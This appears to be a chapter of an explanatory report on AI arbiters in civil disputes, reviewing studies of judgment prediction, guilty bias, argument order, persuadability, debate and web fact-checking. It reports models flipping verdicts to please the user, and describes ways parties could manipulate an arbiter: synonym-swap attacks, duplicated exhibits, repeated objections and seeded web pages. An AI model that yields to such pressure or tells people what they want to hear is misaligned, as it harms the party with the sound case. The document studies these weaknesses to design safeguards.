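*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) describes a model that uses filings to forecast whether a plaintiff will win, lose or settle. When the model put the probability of a loss above 90%, the plaintiff lost 95% of the time. Its inputs included the types of party and the amount of damages claimed. An insurer can reasonably use these to forecast a result, but an arbiter that ruled against a tenant because tenants usually lose would be unfair.

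### Inferring the facts from the evidence

Liu and colleagues tried to measure what the court-written facts contribute. They collected 657 Chinese civil cases of ten types, including house leases. Each case included the plaintiff's claims and a list of the evidence each side had filed. Models had to predict whether the court supported each claim fully, partly or not at all.

In one case, a landlord demanded about 142,000 yuan from a tenant who had run a restaurant. The tenant filed a chat record to show that the restaurant had moved out on 31 May, but according to the landlord's documents, the tenant was still there in July. The judge concluded from the tenant's own chat record that the tenant had not left before 7 July, and awarded the landlord about 36,000 yuan.

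The table gives the average accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two smaller general-purpose models. For the middle row, the models wrote their own findings of fact from the evidence before predicting the judgment.

| Input | All cases | Defendant filed evidence | Defendant filed no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides' evidence | 46.7% | 43.6% | 51.6% |
| Evidence and the model's own findings | 48.2% | 44.1% | 54.4% |
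| The court's facts | 50.5% | 45.9% | 57.5% |

Accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points when the models were given the evidence instead of the court's facts, and having them write findings first recovered 1.4 points. The drop looks small partly because the models did badly even with the court's facts. Always answering "fully supported" would have been right 38.7% of the time. A model that applies the law poorly has less accuracy to lose when it also has to guess the facts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most accurate of the four models, lost 5.1 and 5.6 points, and the weakest lost nothing.

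The experiment doesn't remove hindsight completely, because Liu and colleagues had to take the descriptions of the evidence from the published judgments too. Models from 2026 may also weigh evidence better than the 2024 models tested here.

Cases in which the defendant filed evidence were harder to predict. Liu and colleagues suggest that counterevidence makes it harder for the models to infer the facts. Their figures only partly support this, because the gap between these cases and the others was wider, at 11.6 points, when the models were given the court's facts and didn't need to infer them. Contested cases may be harder mainly because they often end in partial wins, where knowing who was right isn't enough to predict the judgment.

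A clearer warning comes from cases where the defendant filed no evidence but the court still rejected every claim. The models that wrote their own findings, including two small legal models, were right on only 12% of these claims on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 19% and GPT-4o on 30%. When the court accepted every claim in an unopposed case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 94% of the time. Judging from the percentages, the rejected group had only 57 claims, so the exact rates are uncertain. Predicting a win for an unopposed plaintiff is also a good strategy for a forecaster, since such plaintiffs usually win something, but an arbiter has to notice when the landlord's unanswered file doesn't prove his claim.

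### Who comes last, and who files more

Liu and colleagues also changed the order of the evidence in cases where both sides had filed some. They conclude that models favor the side whose evidence comes last. The effect was strong in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which predicted that the plaintiff would lose everything in 18.4% of cases when the defendant's evidence came last and in 1.8% when the plaintiff's did. Plaintiffs actually lost everything in 17.2% of cases.

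The other models were much less sensitive to order. Averaged over six models, the predicted share of total defeats rose from 6.0% to 8.8% when the defendant came last, but nearly all of that increase came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o's share hardly changed. The average share of total victories for the plaintiff was slightly higher when the plaintiff came last (19.2% versus 17.5%), though two of the six models showed the opposite effect.

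The more items of evidence the plaintiff had filed relative to the defendant, the more the models tended to overestimate total victories. If an arbiter has the same weakness, a landlord could exploit it by filing five photographs of the same patch of plaster as five exhibits. An operator could group documents by the fact they are meant to prove, so the five photographs would count as one exhibit.

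### When an indispensable fact is missing

A prosecutor has to prove every element of a criminal charge. For theft, that includes showing that the property belonged to someone else. Wang and colleagues tested whether models find a charge proven even when the text lacks such a fact, a tendency they call guilty bias.

They started from 280 Chinese criminal cases and compared four versions of each. The full version had all the facts that supported the charge. GPT-5.6 Sol made a shorter version that was still sufficient, one that lacked at least one indispensable fact, and one that contained only the accusation. It could delete facts but not add any that suggested innocence. It was told to keep the two partial versions similar in length so that a model couldn't use length as a clue. Two annotators trained in criminal law then reviewed each case. They disagreed on 21, which went to a senior reviewer,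 and 10 cases were dropped.

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, classified the charge as established in 85% of the insufficient texts from one source and 63% of those from the other. These insufficient texts include the accusation-only versions. The model rejected fewer than 4% of the sufficient texts. GLM-4-9B, another small model, accepted 84% of the insufficient texts from the larger source.

Wang and colleagues also rewrote 1,150 other cases at three levels of detail. The table shows how often versions of Qwen3-8B found the charge established.

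| Text | Original model | Fine-tuned | Stricter threshold | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accusation only | 93.8% | 100.0% | 0.2% | 10.3% |
| Some of the facts | 94.8% | 98.3% | 34.8% | 76.0% |
| All the facts | 97.7% | 99.0% | 69.4% | 86.1% |

The original model hardly distinguished a bare accusation from a fully described crime. Its predictions may have depended on whether the text matched the name of the charge, and an accusation always matches.

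Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned model shows that a high score can be misleading. They trained it on 9,181 pairs of cases, each containing a text that established the charge and an edited version that did not, for example because the defendant now acted in self-defence. Two law students independently checked every pair, and a law professor settled their disagreements. The fine-tuned model scored about 99% on new pairs of the same kind, but it also accepted 94% to 97% of the insufficient texts.

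The training pairs probably explain this. Every text that failed to establish the charge did so because it stated a fact that defeated the charge, never because a fact was missing. The model could therefore learn to convict unless it saw an excuse. An arbiter that learned this rule would award the landlord all 2,000 euros unless the file mentioned old paint, which the landlord has no reason to mention.

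### What editing the model changes

PROSE, the method that gives Wang and colleagues' paper its name, changes some of the model's parameters, or weights. For pairs that the model already judges correctly, the method measures how the model's internal state differs between the two texts just before it answers. For pairs where the model convicts both times, it uses that difference to look for a small push that would reverse the wrong verdict, and weakens the parts of the push that would also disturb correct convictions. It then finds a change in the weights, Δ*W*, that reproduces the pushes. In simplified form, it minimises:

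‖Δ*W K* − *T*‖² + *ω*‖Δ*W K*₀‖² + *μ*‖Δ*W*‖²

*K* holds the internal states for the cases to correct, *T* holds the desired pushes, and *K*₀ holds the states for cases the model already gets right. The first term is small when the change produces the desired pushes, the second when it has little effect on the cases in *K*₀, and the third when the change itself is small. The constants *ω* and *μ* weight the last two terms.

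The alternative would be to make the model stricter about everything, as with the instruction that made Llama 4 Scout blame more innocent narrators. Wang and colleagues raised Qwen3-8B's threshold for convicting until it corrected as many wrong convictions as PROSE did. The model then lost 17.5% of its correct convictions, compared with 8.5% for PROSE, so the edit was more selective.

It helped less on the texts with missing facts. The edited Qwen3-8B still accepted 46% to 50% of the insufficient texts and now rejected about 14% of the sufficient ones. Overall accuracy rose from 55.7% to 70.4% on cases from the smaller source, but only from 66.9% to 68.4% on those from the larger one.

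Adding a model that acts as defence lawyer gave better results on these cases. In *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026), a model acting as judge writes an initial judgment, another model instance argues for the defence, and the judge then revises the judgment. When Wang and colleagues tested this method with Qwen3-8B, it was right on 73% to 74% of the texts. It accepted 15% to 21% of the insufficient texts but rejected 33% to 38% of the sufficient ones. It also needs several model calls per case.

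In their final prompt, Jeong and Lee tell the judge to ignore any defence point that goes beyond the case facts. The artificial lawyer can therefore object that nobody has proved who owned a bicycle, but it can't reveal a fact that the accuser left out. How much the lawyer would help the tenant depends on who has to prove the age of the paint. If the landlord must prove that he lost 2,000 euros, a file that doesn't give the paint's age has a gap that the lawyer could point to. If the tenant must prove ordinary wear, the landlord's file looks complete without it.

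Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured whether a text contains enough facts, not whether those facts are credible. They also tested two small models that answered without reasoning first, so larger models might do much better.

### Synonym swaps and lawyers

Earlier work on robustness mostly changed single words. Raj and Devi (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Legal Judgement Systems*, had a program find the words that most influenced a classifier and replace them with synonyms. The accuracy of BERT, a language model from 2018, fell from 81% to 33% on European human rights cases. Training on altered texts raised their best model's accuracy under attack from 39% to 69%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues reversed a prediction by a legal version of BERT by changing a few characters, and found that its predictions depended mostly on punctuation marks and function words such as "the".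 Hu, Liu and colleagues, in *J&H*, later tested large language models by injecting legal knowledge into their input.

A model that withstands synonym swaps may still be swayed by how a lawyer presents the facts. The program that swaps synonyms keeps every fact and changes a few words, often awkwardly, as when it turned "failed" into "faulted". A lawyer chooses which facts to include, which to put first and whose conduct to describe in detail, and the result reads naturally. This difference probably matters, because changing the viewpoint flipped far more verdicts than surface edits did in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment.

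Training against word swaps also prepares the model poorly for one-sided facts. It teaches the model to ignore synonym changes, which shouldn't affect a verdict. But a lawyer's version may contain different facts, and the arbiter should sometimes respond to those.

### Citing the law

Parties can cite legal authority as well as facts. Some citations should change a verdict, such as a binding precedent that the arbiter had overlooked, but others add nothing, such as a claim that an eminent lawyer supports the landlord.

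*AFL-Law* (2026) tests whether models ignore irrelevant cues in 100 cases from the Supreme Court of India. It adds cues of authority that have no legal substance, reframes the cases persuasively or translates them, and checks whether the verdicts stay the same. The models include GPT-5.4, Llama 4 and two versions of Grok.

A model that resists appeals to authority may still give in to repeated disagreement. *Resistant to Lawyers, Defeated by Disagreement* (2026) reports that one model ranked second-safest on a standard test of deference to authority but kept its answers under repeated pressure on fewer than 7% of items. It gave up most of its correct answers after ordinary disagreement, before anyone claimed a professional qualification. None of the objections had any legal support.

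A landlord could wear down a mediator that chats with the parties by replying repeatedly, without citing any law. This is less of a risk for an arbitrator that reads one set of documents. An operator could have a separate model check whether each new message contains a fact or legal rule not already in the file, and keep the earlier finding if it doesn't. Citations are easier to check than a party's memory, because an arbiter can look up whether a published judgment exists. But an arbiter that checks only the landlord's citations won't find cases he chose to leave out.

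### The test that is missing

No published experiment seems to have rewritten the same case for the claimant and for the defendant and compared the verdicts of current models. AFL-Law comes close, but it draws its cases from a dataset that lacks the evidence the parties submitted. Seojin Hwang and colleagues slanted each Supreme Court case in only one direction and tested only small models.

In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), simulated jurors read pairs of cases with the same background and evidence. A model wrote the pairs and was told to change the defendant's personal background and speech. Because both change together, a difference between the two verdicts could come from either the speech or a stereotype about the defendant.

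A better test could start with 200 closed deposit disputes for which researchers have the whole file. For each dispute, one lawyer would write the facts for the landlord and another for the tenant. Each lawyer would write two versions, one that includes every relevant fact and differs from the other lawyer's only in order and wording, and one that may leave facts out. Neither lawyer could state anything false. To check that the versions differed as intended, researchers could use a method from Cho and colleagues, who had a model classify each fact as favorable, unfavorable or neutral for a given party.

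Each model would then judge every version several times. The main result would be:

gap = average over cases of [ *P*(landlord wins, given his lawyer's version) − *P*(landlord wins, given the tenant's lawyer's version) ]

If the gaps in individual cases had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, the average over 200 cases would have a standard error of about 3 points, which is small enough to detect an average gap of 10 points.

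When both versions contain every fact, the gap should be close to zero. When the lawyers may leave facts out, even a perfect reader would show a gap, so researchers would need experienced adjudicators to judge the same versions for comparison. If the models' gap were larger than the adjudicators', the models would be too trusting of one-sided facts. If the two gaps were about the same, a better model might not help much, and the operator would need to get the missing facts from the parties.

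## Does hearing both sides correct the verdict?

A language model given only one side of a dispute tends to favor that side. Courts guard against the same fault in judges by requiring them to hear both parties, a rule known as *audi alteram partem*. In the deposit dispute, the tenant's reply could correct the landlord's account by adding a fact, such as a photograph of yellow paint from the day the tenant moved in. It could also expose a weakness in the claim, such as the painter's quote including three undamaged walls.

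But the tenant still can't supply a fact that only the landlord knows. Economists who model competing advocates also find that the outcome depends heavily on what each side knows and can prove. A second account also creates a new problem, because the arbiter has to choose between the two, and the party with the better argument may be wrong.

### One adviser or two

Researchers studying how people could supervise more capable AI systems have compared judges who hear one adviser with judges who hear two. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had judges choose between a right and a wrong answer to questions about science-fiction stories that only the advisers could read. In "consultancy", one adviser argued for an answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask questions. In "debate", two advisers argued for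 opposite answers over three rounds.

Model judges were right 48% of the time when they saw only the question, 54% with one adviser and 76% with two debating advisers. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no adviser, 78% with one and 88% with two. Khan and colleagues then made the advisers more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made judges less accurate when they heard a single adviser but more accurate when they heard a debate, because the extra skill helped the debater with the right answer more.

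Part of the benefit may come just from seeing both cases. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a study that compared debate with several alternatives. The strongest alternative was "double consultancy", in which a judge reads an adviser's case for each answer but the advisers don't rebut each other.

The truth was easier to find in Khan's experiment than it would be in the deposit dispute. Both debaters had read the same story, so the one with the right answer could quote the passage that proved it. A tool also marked every quotation that matched the text, and Khan and colleagues told the judges to trust only those. The landlord and the tenant know different things, and no tool can confirm that the plaster was loose in March.

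Later experiments have had mixed results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), all five types of judge did better after debate than after consultancy. After a debate, people were right 70.1% of the time and GPT-4o 69.8%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), the debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with no hidden text. They argued about little-known scientific and technical topics, such as whether the United States limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. About half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic.

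Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. A single adviser made no significant difference; accuracy was 51.3% before and 48.8% after. Among model judges that started without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. These models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn from a debate than an arbiter that knows nothing about the wall. Carro and colleagues cite a finding by Elasky and colleagues that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling which answer is right. Parties to a dispute usually know more than the arbiter, which is a reason to expect some benefit from hearing both.

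### When one side has the better advocate

In Carro's experiment, the same model argued both sides. A letting agent may have a better model than the tenant, or may have a lawyer. Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how much that advantage helps in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*.

Suttle and Lillis took 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. A dissent shows that competent lawyers can disagree about the answer. A model summarised the facts and the legal question in each case. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words, half for each side. Twenty judge set-ups, some of them the same model with more or less reasoning, read the facts, the question and one argument per side, and named a winner.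 The two arguments always came from different advocates, assigned to the sides at random.

Each advocate therefore had the stronger side of a case about as often as the weaker one, and would win about half its trials if only the merits counted. Persuadability is the distance from that half. For two advocates who meet in *n* trials and win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of them, it is:

*p*₂ = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

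The score runs from 0, when the two advocates win equally often, to 0.5, when one wins every time. If one advocate wins 85 of 116 trials and the other wins 31, the score is 54/232, or 0.23, and the better advocate has won 73% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this score for its most unequal pair of advocates. Suttle and Lillis calculate a judge's average score by adding up the difference in wins, |*m*₁ − *m*₂|, for all six pairs of advocates and dividing by twice the total number of trials.

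Every judge could be persuaded to some extent. Suttle and Lillis report that the stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge, and 63% to over 90% of the time in the most unequal pairs. If 600 euros depended on a question as open as these, raising the chance of winning from 50% to 73% would be worth about 140 euros to the party with the better advocate. The gain should be smaller on easy questions, where a competent judge finds the answer whatever the parties write.

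The parties in these cases disagreed only about the law. Every judge read the same summary of the facts, and Suttle and Lillis told the advocates to be honest and faithful to it. The scores therefore show how much an advocate's skill matters when neither side can mislead the judge about events. Skill could matter more when the facts are contested, because a model can check a legal argument against the law it knows but has no similar check on a party's account of events. It could also matter less if one side has a document that settles the dispute. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of skill in such disputes.

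### Firm judgment or a coin toss?

A low score doesn't mean that a judge is good. Suppose one judge works out its own answer to every case and never changes it, while another tosses a coin. Each advocate wins about half its trials before either judge, so both judges look equally hard to persuade. The advocates' wins would rarely split exactly evenly, so with about 100 trials per pair, as in this experiment, chance alone produces an average score of about 0.04. The lowest average scores, between 0.08 and 0.10, are therefore only about 0.04 to 0.06 above the chance level.

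Suttle and Lillis ran extra trials to tell firm judges from random ones. In the one-argument trials, each judge decided a case from the facts and the legal question alone, then decided it afresh after reading GPT-5.1's argument for the side it had rejected. A firm judge should rarely change its answer. In the reversed-order trials, the judges saw every contest between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 again, with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order. The order is legally irrelevant, so a good judge should pick the same winner both times.

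The table shows eight of the 20 set-ups. It includes an estimated noise floor, based on how consistently each model answered when it read no arguments. The floor is a range because it depends on whether a model's answers vary a little on every case or a lot on a few.

| Judge | Average persuadability | Changed by reversed order | Noise floor (estimated) | Changed by one argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
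| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 0.089 | 58% | 28–40% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 0.103 | 18% | 3–6% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.108 | 17% | 7–13% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning | 0.110 | 11% | 8–15% | 7% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.117 | 35% | 12–21% | 75% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 0.185 | 16% | 8–15% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 0.195 | 26% | 6–11% | 93% |
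| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with reasoning | 0.201 | 27% | 15–26% | 82% |

(Google retired Gemini 3 Pro during the study, so the last three figures in its row are for Gemini 3.1 Pro.)

GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest persuadability score, but a single argument changed its answer in 82% of cases. It seems to have followed whatever it had just read, so two opposing arguments roughly cancelled out. Reversing their order changed 58% of its results, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a similar persuadability score but changed its answer in only 11% of the one-argument trials.

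Across the 20 set-ups, reversing the order changed between 11% and 58% of results. Suttle and Lillis conclude that this is substantially more than ordinary instability in almost every case, but they compare it with how often a single run differed from a model's usual answer, which understates how often two runs differ by chance. Compared with the noise floors in the table, Gemini's 11% is no more than chance would produce, and the figures for DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite are barely above that level. The order effect is clearer for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-32B.

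A stable verdict is weak evidence of a correct one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly preferred one side in 13 of the 15 cases, whichever advocates argued them, but that side had won in court in only six of those 13. Real judges had split on these cases, so disagreeing with the majority doesn't prove the model wrong.

How an operator presents the other side's argument also matters. In another version of the one-argument trials, Suttle and Lillis left the judge's first decision in the conversation and sent the opposing argument as a reply from the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with more reasoning, then changed its answer in 55% of cases, up from 11%. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning went from 29% to 88%. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to the models' tendency to please the user. GPT-5.1, however, changed its answer less often when it could see its first decision. An operator who wants the tenant's reply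 judged on its merits could therefore start a new conversation with the whole file, rather than send the reply to a model that has already given the landlord a view.

### What wins the argument

Some persuasion is desirable, because a good argument may contain a point the judge would otherwise have missed. Suttle and Lillis tried to separate legal content from skilful writing by giving some advocates a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. If only content mattered, the summary should have helped weak advocates catch up with strong ones. The judges' average persuadability fell in 14 of 20 set-ups, but the differences were small and none was statistically significant.

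In a more direct test, each advocate argued against a copy of itself, and only one of the two had the summary. The version with the summary won more often in all eight combinations of two advocates and four judges. The summary helped GPT-4o more (win rates of 56% to 68%) than GPT-5.1 (51% to 59%). Suttle and Lillis calculate that eight wins out of eight would be very unlikely by chance. Their calculation treats the eight results as independent, but four judges ruled on each advocate's work, so it probably overstates the evidence. Still, the pattern suggests that content plays some part.

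Suttle and Lillis also compared American and Irish cases. Models probably know more American law than Irish law, so if the content of arguments persuades them, they should respond more to good arguments in American cases. Persuadability was lower in the Irish cases in 34 of 40 comparisons. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 0.197 in the American cases and 0.068 in the Irish ones. With only a third of the trials per country, a judge that ignored the advocates would score about 0.07, so this judge may not have responded to the quality of the Irish arguments. But each country had only five cases, and differences between the cases could explain the result.

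Making more arguments had a small effect, and its direction depended on the judge. The advocate who made more separate points won 55% to 59% of the time when a Qwen model was judging, but 43% to 45% when Gemini 3 Pro was. A letting agent who knew which model the provider used could adjust the length of the claim to suit it.

To see whether the model judges favored arguments people find strong, Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates to compare 180 pairs of arguments for the same side. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the model judges did. But neither graduate ranked GPT-4o's last, as the model judges consistently did. The model judges therefore seem to respond to something the graduates didn't value.

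The graduates are a weak benchmark because they agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.116. The graduates also judged the arguments, not the cases, so the experiment can't show whether a human judge would be more or less persuadable than a model. Suttle and Lillis say the right comparison is with senior lawyers and judges, whom they didn't test.

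### The first word and the last

In the reversed-order trials, some judges consistently favored a party based on whether they read about it first or second. Mistral Small 3.2 chose the second party in 65% of trials and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 59%, while Qwen3-8B with reasoning chose the first in 58%. The party that came last also had an advantage in the Chinese civil cases that Liu and colleagues tested, though mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the predictor.

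Debates have a similar problem when the speakers take turns. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) tested debates in which one model argued after seeing the other's argument. Carro and colleagues report that judges in such debates can favor the second speaker, and so had both debaters write each round at the same time. Parties in an arbitration usually take turns too, with the landlord filing a claim and the tenant answering it. The tenant needs to see the claim first, so an operator can't have both write at once, but could allow each side one further submission, filed simultaneously.

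The party who goes first may have a different advantage if the arbiter forms an early view and keeps it. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* reports that simulated jurors reached the same verdict with and without the defendant's statement in about 70% to 80% of cases. The paper compares this with research finding that most human jurors keep to their first impression.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because each model judged the case with and without the defendant's statement in separate runs, so no earlier impression could influence its verdict. The statements also consisted mainly of emotional appeals and justifications, which may have given a careful juror little reason to change a verdict. Still, the result shows that a reply from the accused often makes no difference to these models' verdicts, whatever the cause.

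An operator can at least detect order effects by running each case twice, with the parties in opposite orders. If the two verdicts differ, a human should decide. With judges like Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.5, a human would decide roughly one case in nine to one in five if the questions were as hard as those in the appeals.

### When the evidence points both ways

Hearing both sides often leaves the arbiter with good evidence for each. In the deposit dispute, the landlord might file a builder's letter saying the plaster was sound, and the tenant might file a message from spring complaining that it was loose. An arbiter that can't tell which is right should be able to say so.

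Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested whether models do this when they check factual claims. The models could judge that the evidence supported a claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. Xu used 285 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence that people had gathered and labelled. Of these, 150 were labelled as having conflicting evidence. One was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a reservation about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. A panel of three models judged the claim refuted, with an average confidence of 0.96.

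The panel, which decided by majority vote, chose a side on 18.7% of the conflicting claims. Four other models, judging alone, did so on 21.3% (Mistral Small 4), 29.3% (GPT-5.6 Terra), 30.0% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 48.0% (gpt-oss-120b). All of them had detailed instructions on when to answer "conflicting", with three worked examples. When Xu replaced these with a short description of each option, the four models chose a side on 59% to 64% of the claims. It is unclear whether the detailed instructions also led to more false findings of conflict on one-sided claims, because Xu reports in one place that these fell with the short version and in another that they rose.

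Models that overlook a conflict need a different remedy from models that notice it and choose a side anyway. Xu asked each model in a new conversation whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and required a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 claims where it had wrongly chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. They reported a conflict in only 8% and 12%, respectively, of the one-sided claims they had decided correctly. The other two models failed Xu's check that the question measured recognition reliably, so little can be concluded from their results.

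These findings suggest the two models often had the information they needed and didn't use it in the verdict. But the new question directed their attention to conflict, so we can't be sure they had noticed it while deciding. The models' reported confidence didn't help identify wrong verdicts either. The panel's average was 0.90 when it wrongly chose a side and 0.93 when it was right to choose one.

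The labels may also be unreliable. When two reviewers applied the same written rules to 20 of the claims, one marked three as conflicting and the other marked two different claims. A reader could reasonably call the claim about face masks refuted, since it makes no exception for anyone. Xu therefore doesn't claim that people would confirm the error rates, and the true rates could be lower.

### Letting an arbiter say "I cannot tell"

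In law, the burden of proof determines who gets the money when the evidence is balanced. A party who has to prove a fact loses on that point if the evidence doesn't establish it. If the landlord must prove that the tenant caused the damage, and the arbiter can't tell whether the plaster was already loose, the tenant keeps the 600 euros.

An operator could therefore ask the model for a separate finding on each contested fact, allow "the evidence conflicts" and "there is no evidence" as answers, and apply the burden of proof in a later step. A model that must name a winner straight away can't report that the evidence is conflicting or missing. The operator would also have to explain when to use these answers, because offering them isn't enough, as Xu's short instructions show.

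If GPT-5.6 Terra behaved as it did in Xu's test, asking it a fresh question about conflict would catch about two-thirds of the cases in which it had wrongly taken a side, leaving 15 of the 150 conflicting claims undetected. It would also send 8% of the correctly decided one-sided cases to a human unnecessarily. That extra review seems acceptable when a person has to sign the award anyway, as under the American Arbitration Association's procedure.

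Making the model list the evidence for each side before it decides was less selective. With this method, GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly took a side on 18% of the conflicting claims, down from 29%, but called 20% of the one-sided claims conflicting, up from 9%. This removed 17 errors and added 11. The method helped gpt-oss-120b without making it call more one-sided claims conflicting, and it didn't help Mistral Small 4.

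A vote among several models can hide doubt. In 13 of the 27 cases in which Xu's panel wrongly took a side, one model had declined to take a side and the other two outvoted it. Labeling a claim "conflicting" whenever at least one model voted that way reduced the panel's errors on conflicting claims from 18.7% to 10.0%, but the share of one-sided claims it decided correctly fell from 78% to 67%. Discussion between the models may not help either. In Carro's panels of copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one.

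An "I cannot tell" option also gives a party a reason to create doubt. If the landlord has the burden of proof, a tenant who did tear off sound plaster can win by filing an invented complaint that makes the evidence look balanced. The instructions would therefore have to count only conflicts between pieces of evidence that deserve some weight, since otherwise a bare denial would defeat any claim.

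## Can an arbiter check the facts online without being misled?

When the parties' accounts conflict, an arbiter could look for evidence that neither of them submitted. Many language models can search the web, and a search might find an old advertisement for the flat or the usual price of repairing plaster. But the landlord can place material online for the arbiter to find and treat as support, a tactic called source seeding. The American Arbitration Association and Dyspute.ai avoid this risk by limiting their models to what the parties submit, but this also prevents the models from finding evidence like the old advertisement.

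### From a claim to a verdict

Retrieval-based fact checking means fetching documents and then judging a claim against them, typically in five steps. The table shows these steps for the landlord's claim that the bedroom was freshly painted when the tenant moved in.

| Step | In the deposit dispute | What a party can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Split the claim into questions | When did somebody last paint the bedroom, and who did it? | The wording of the claim, which suggests the questions |
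| Search the web | The system searches for the address and the landlord's name | Which pages exist, and how easily a search engine finds them |
| Rank the passages | The system keeps the few passages that best match each question | How closely a page matches the question |
| Judge each passage | A model decides whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither | Who appears to have written the page, and how directly it addresses the claim |
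| Give a verdict | The model weighs all the passages together | How many passages favor each side |

To rank passages, many systems use a model that turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. If the question's numbers are *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, and the passage's are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the score is:

score = *q*₁*p*₁ + *q*₂*p*₂ + *q*₃*p*₃ + …

A high score means the passage is about the same thing as the question, not that it is true. The landlord also knows roughly what the arbiter will look up, because he made the claim. Mistakes in one step carry into the next. If the only passage left after ranking is one the landlord wrote, a careful model can refuse to rely on it but still won't learn when the room was painted.

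### What makes a page convincing to a model

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, built a system like this to find out which pages' answers a model adopts. They had GPT-4 write questions with disputed answers, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and searched Google for pages on both sides. From each page they kept the passage that best matched the question. Five models, including GPT-4, then read one passage for "yes" and one for "no" and had to pick an answer. A passage's win rate was the share of these pairings in which the model gave the passage's answer.

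For every model except GPT-4, passages that matched the question more closely won much more often. Small edits that made a passage's relevance more obvious but barely changed its content also raised its win rate substantially. Adding scientific references or making the text sound more objective either had no effect on the win rate or lowered it.

Some of this preference for relevance is sensible, since a page about the exact question is often better evidence than one that mentions it in passing. But an author with a stake in the answer can make a page relevant with very little effort. The models tested date from 2023 and may be worse at judging evidence than current ones. Wan and colleagues also left out web addresses and publication dates, so the models had little chance to judge where a passage came from.

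Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the effect of the source. They gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as an invented person's nationality, and attributed each table to an invented source. To measure how much the sources mattered, they compared the probability of answer A with and without them:

source preference = *P*(A, with sources) − *P*(A, without sources)

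All the models favored facts with a named source over facts without one. Most ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. They also favored newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

These sources were fictional, so the models could judge them only by a name or an audience figure. The models trusted a made-up newspaper more because it was called a "Herald", a name any website can adopt. In a deposit dispute, this tendency could favor a letting agency with a large following over a tenant who posts under a username, although Schuster and colleagues did not test companies.

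Asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor way to predict its decisions. Schuster and colleagues compared what models answered when asked directly with how they resolved conflicts, and the two pointed in opposite directions in 38 of 195 comparisons. Wan and colleagues likewise found little connection between a model's rating of a passage and how often the model sided with that passage. An operator should therefore test the arbiter on conflicting passages rather than ask it to describe its standards.

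### One page, copied

Repetition can override a source's credibility. Schuster and colleagues tested 13 models on conflicts between a government agency and two social media accounts that agreed with each other. When each account had its own copy of the same table, the models' preference shifted toward the accounts by an average of 33.9 points, and all 13 now sided with them. When a single table listed both accounts as its sources, the shift was only 6.2 points, and the models still favored the government. Showing one account's table twice shifted the preference by 30.0 points, although this added no new source.

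The models responded mostly to seeing the text again. A second independent source added only about 4 points to the effect of repetition alone.

A careful reader would do the opposite. Let *L* be how many times likelier a page is to exist if the claim is true than if it is false. Each independent page multiplies the odds that the claim is true by *L*, so *k* of them give:

odds after reading = odds before × *L*ᵏ

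If *L* is 2 and the claim starts at 50%, three independent pages raise its probability to 89%. Three copies of one page should count once, which gives 67%. If the landlord would have published the page whether or not the claim was true, *L* is 1 and the probability stays at 50%, however many copies he makes.

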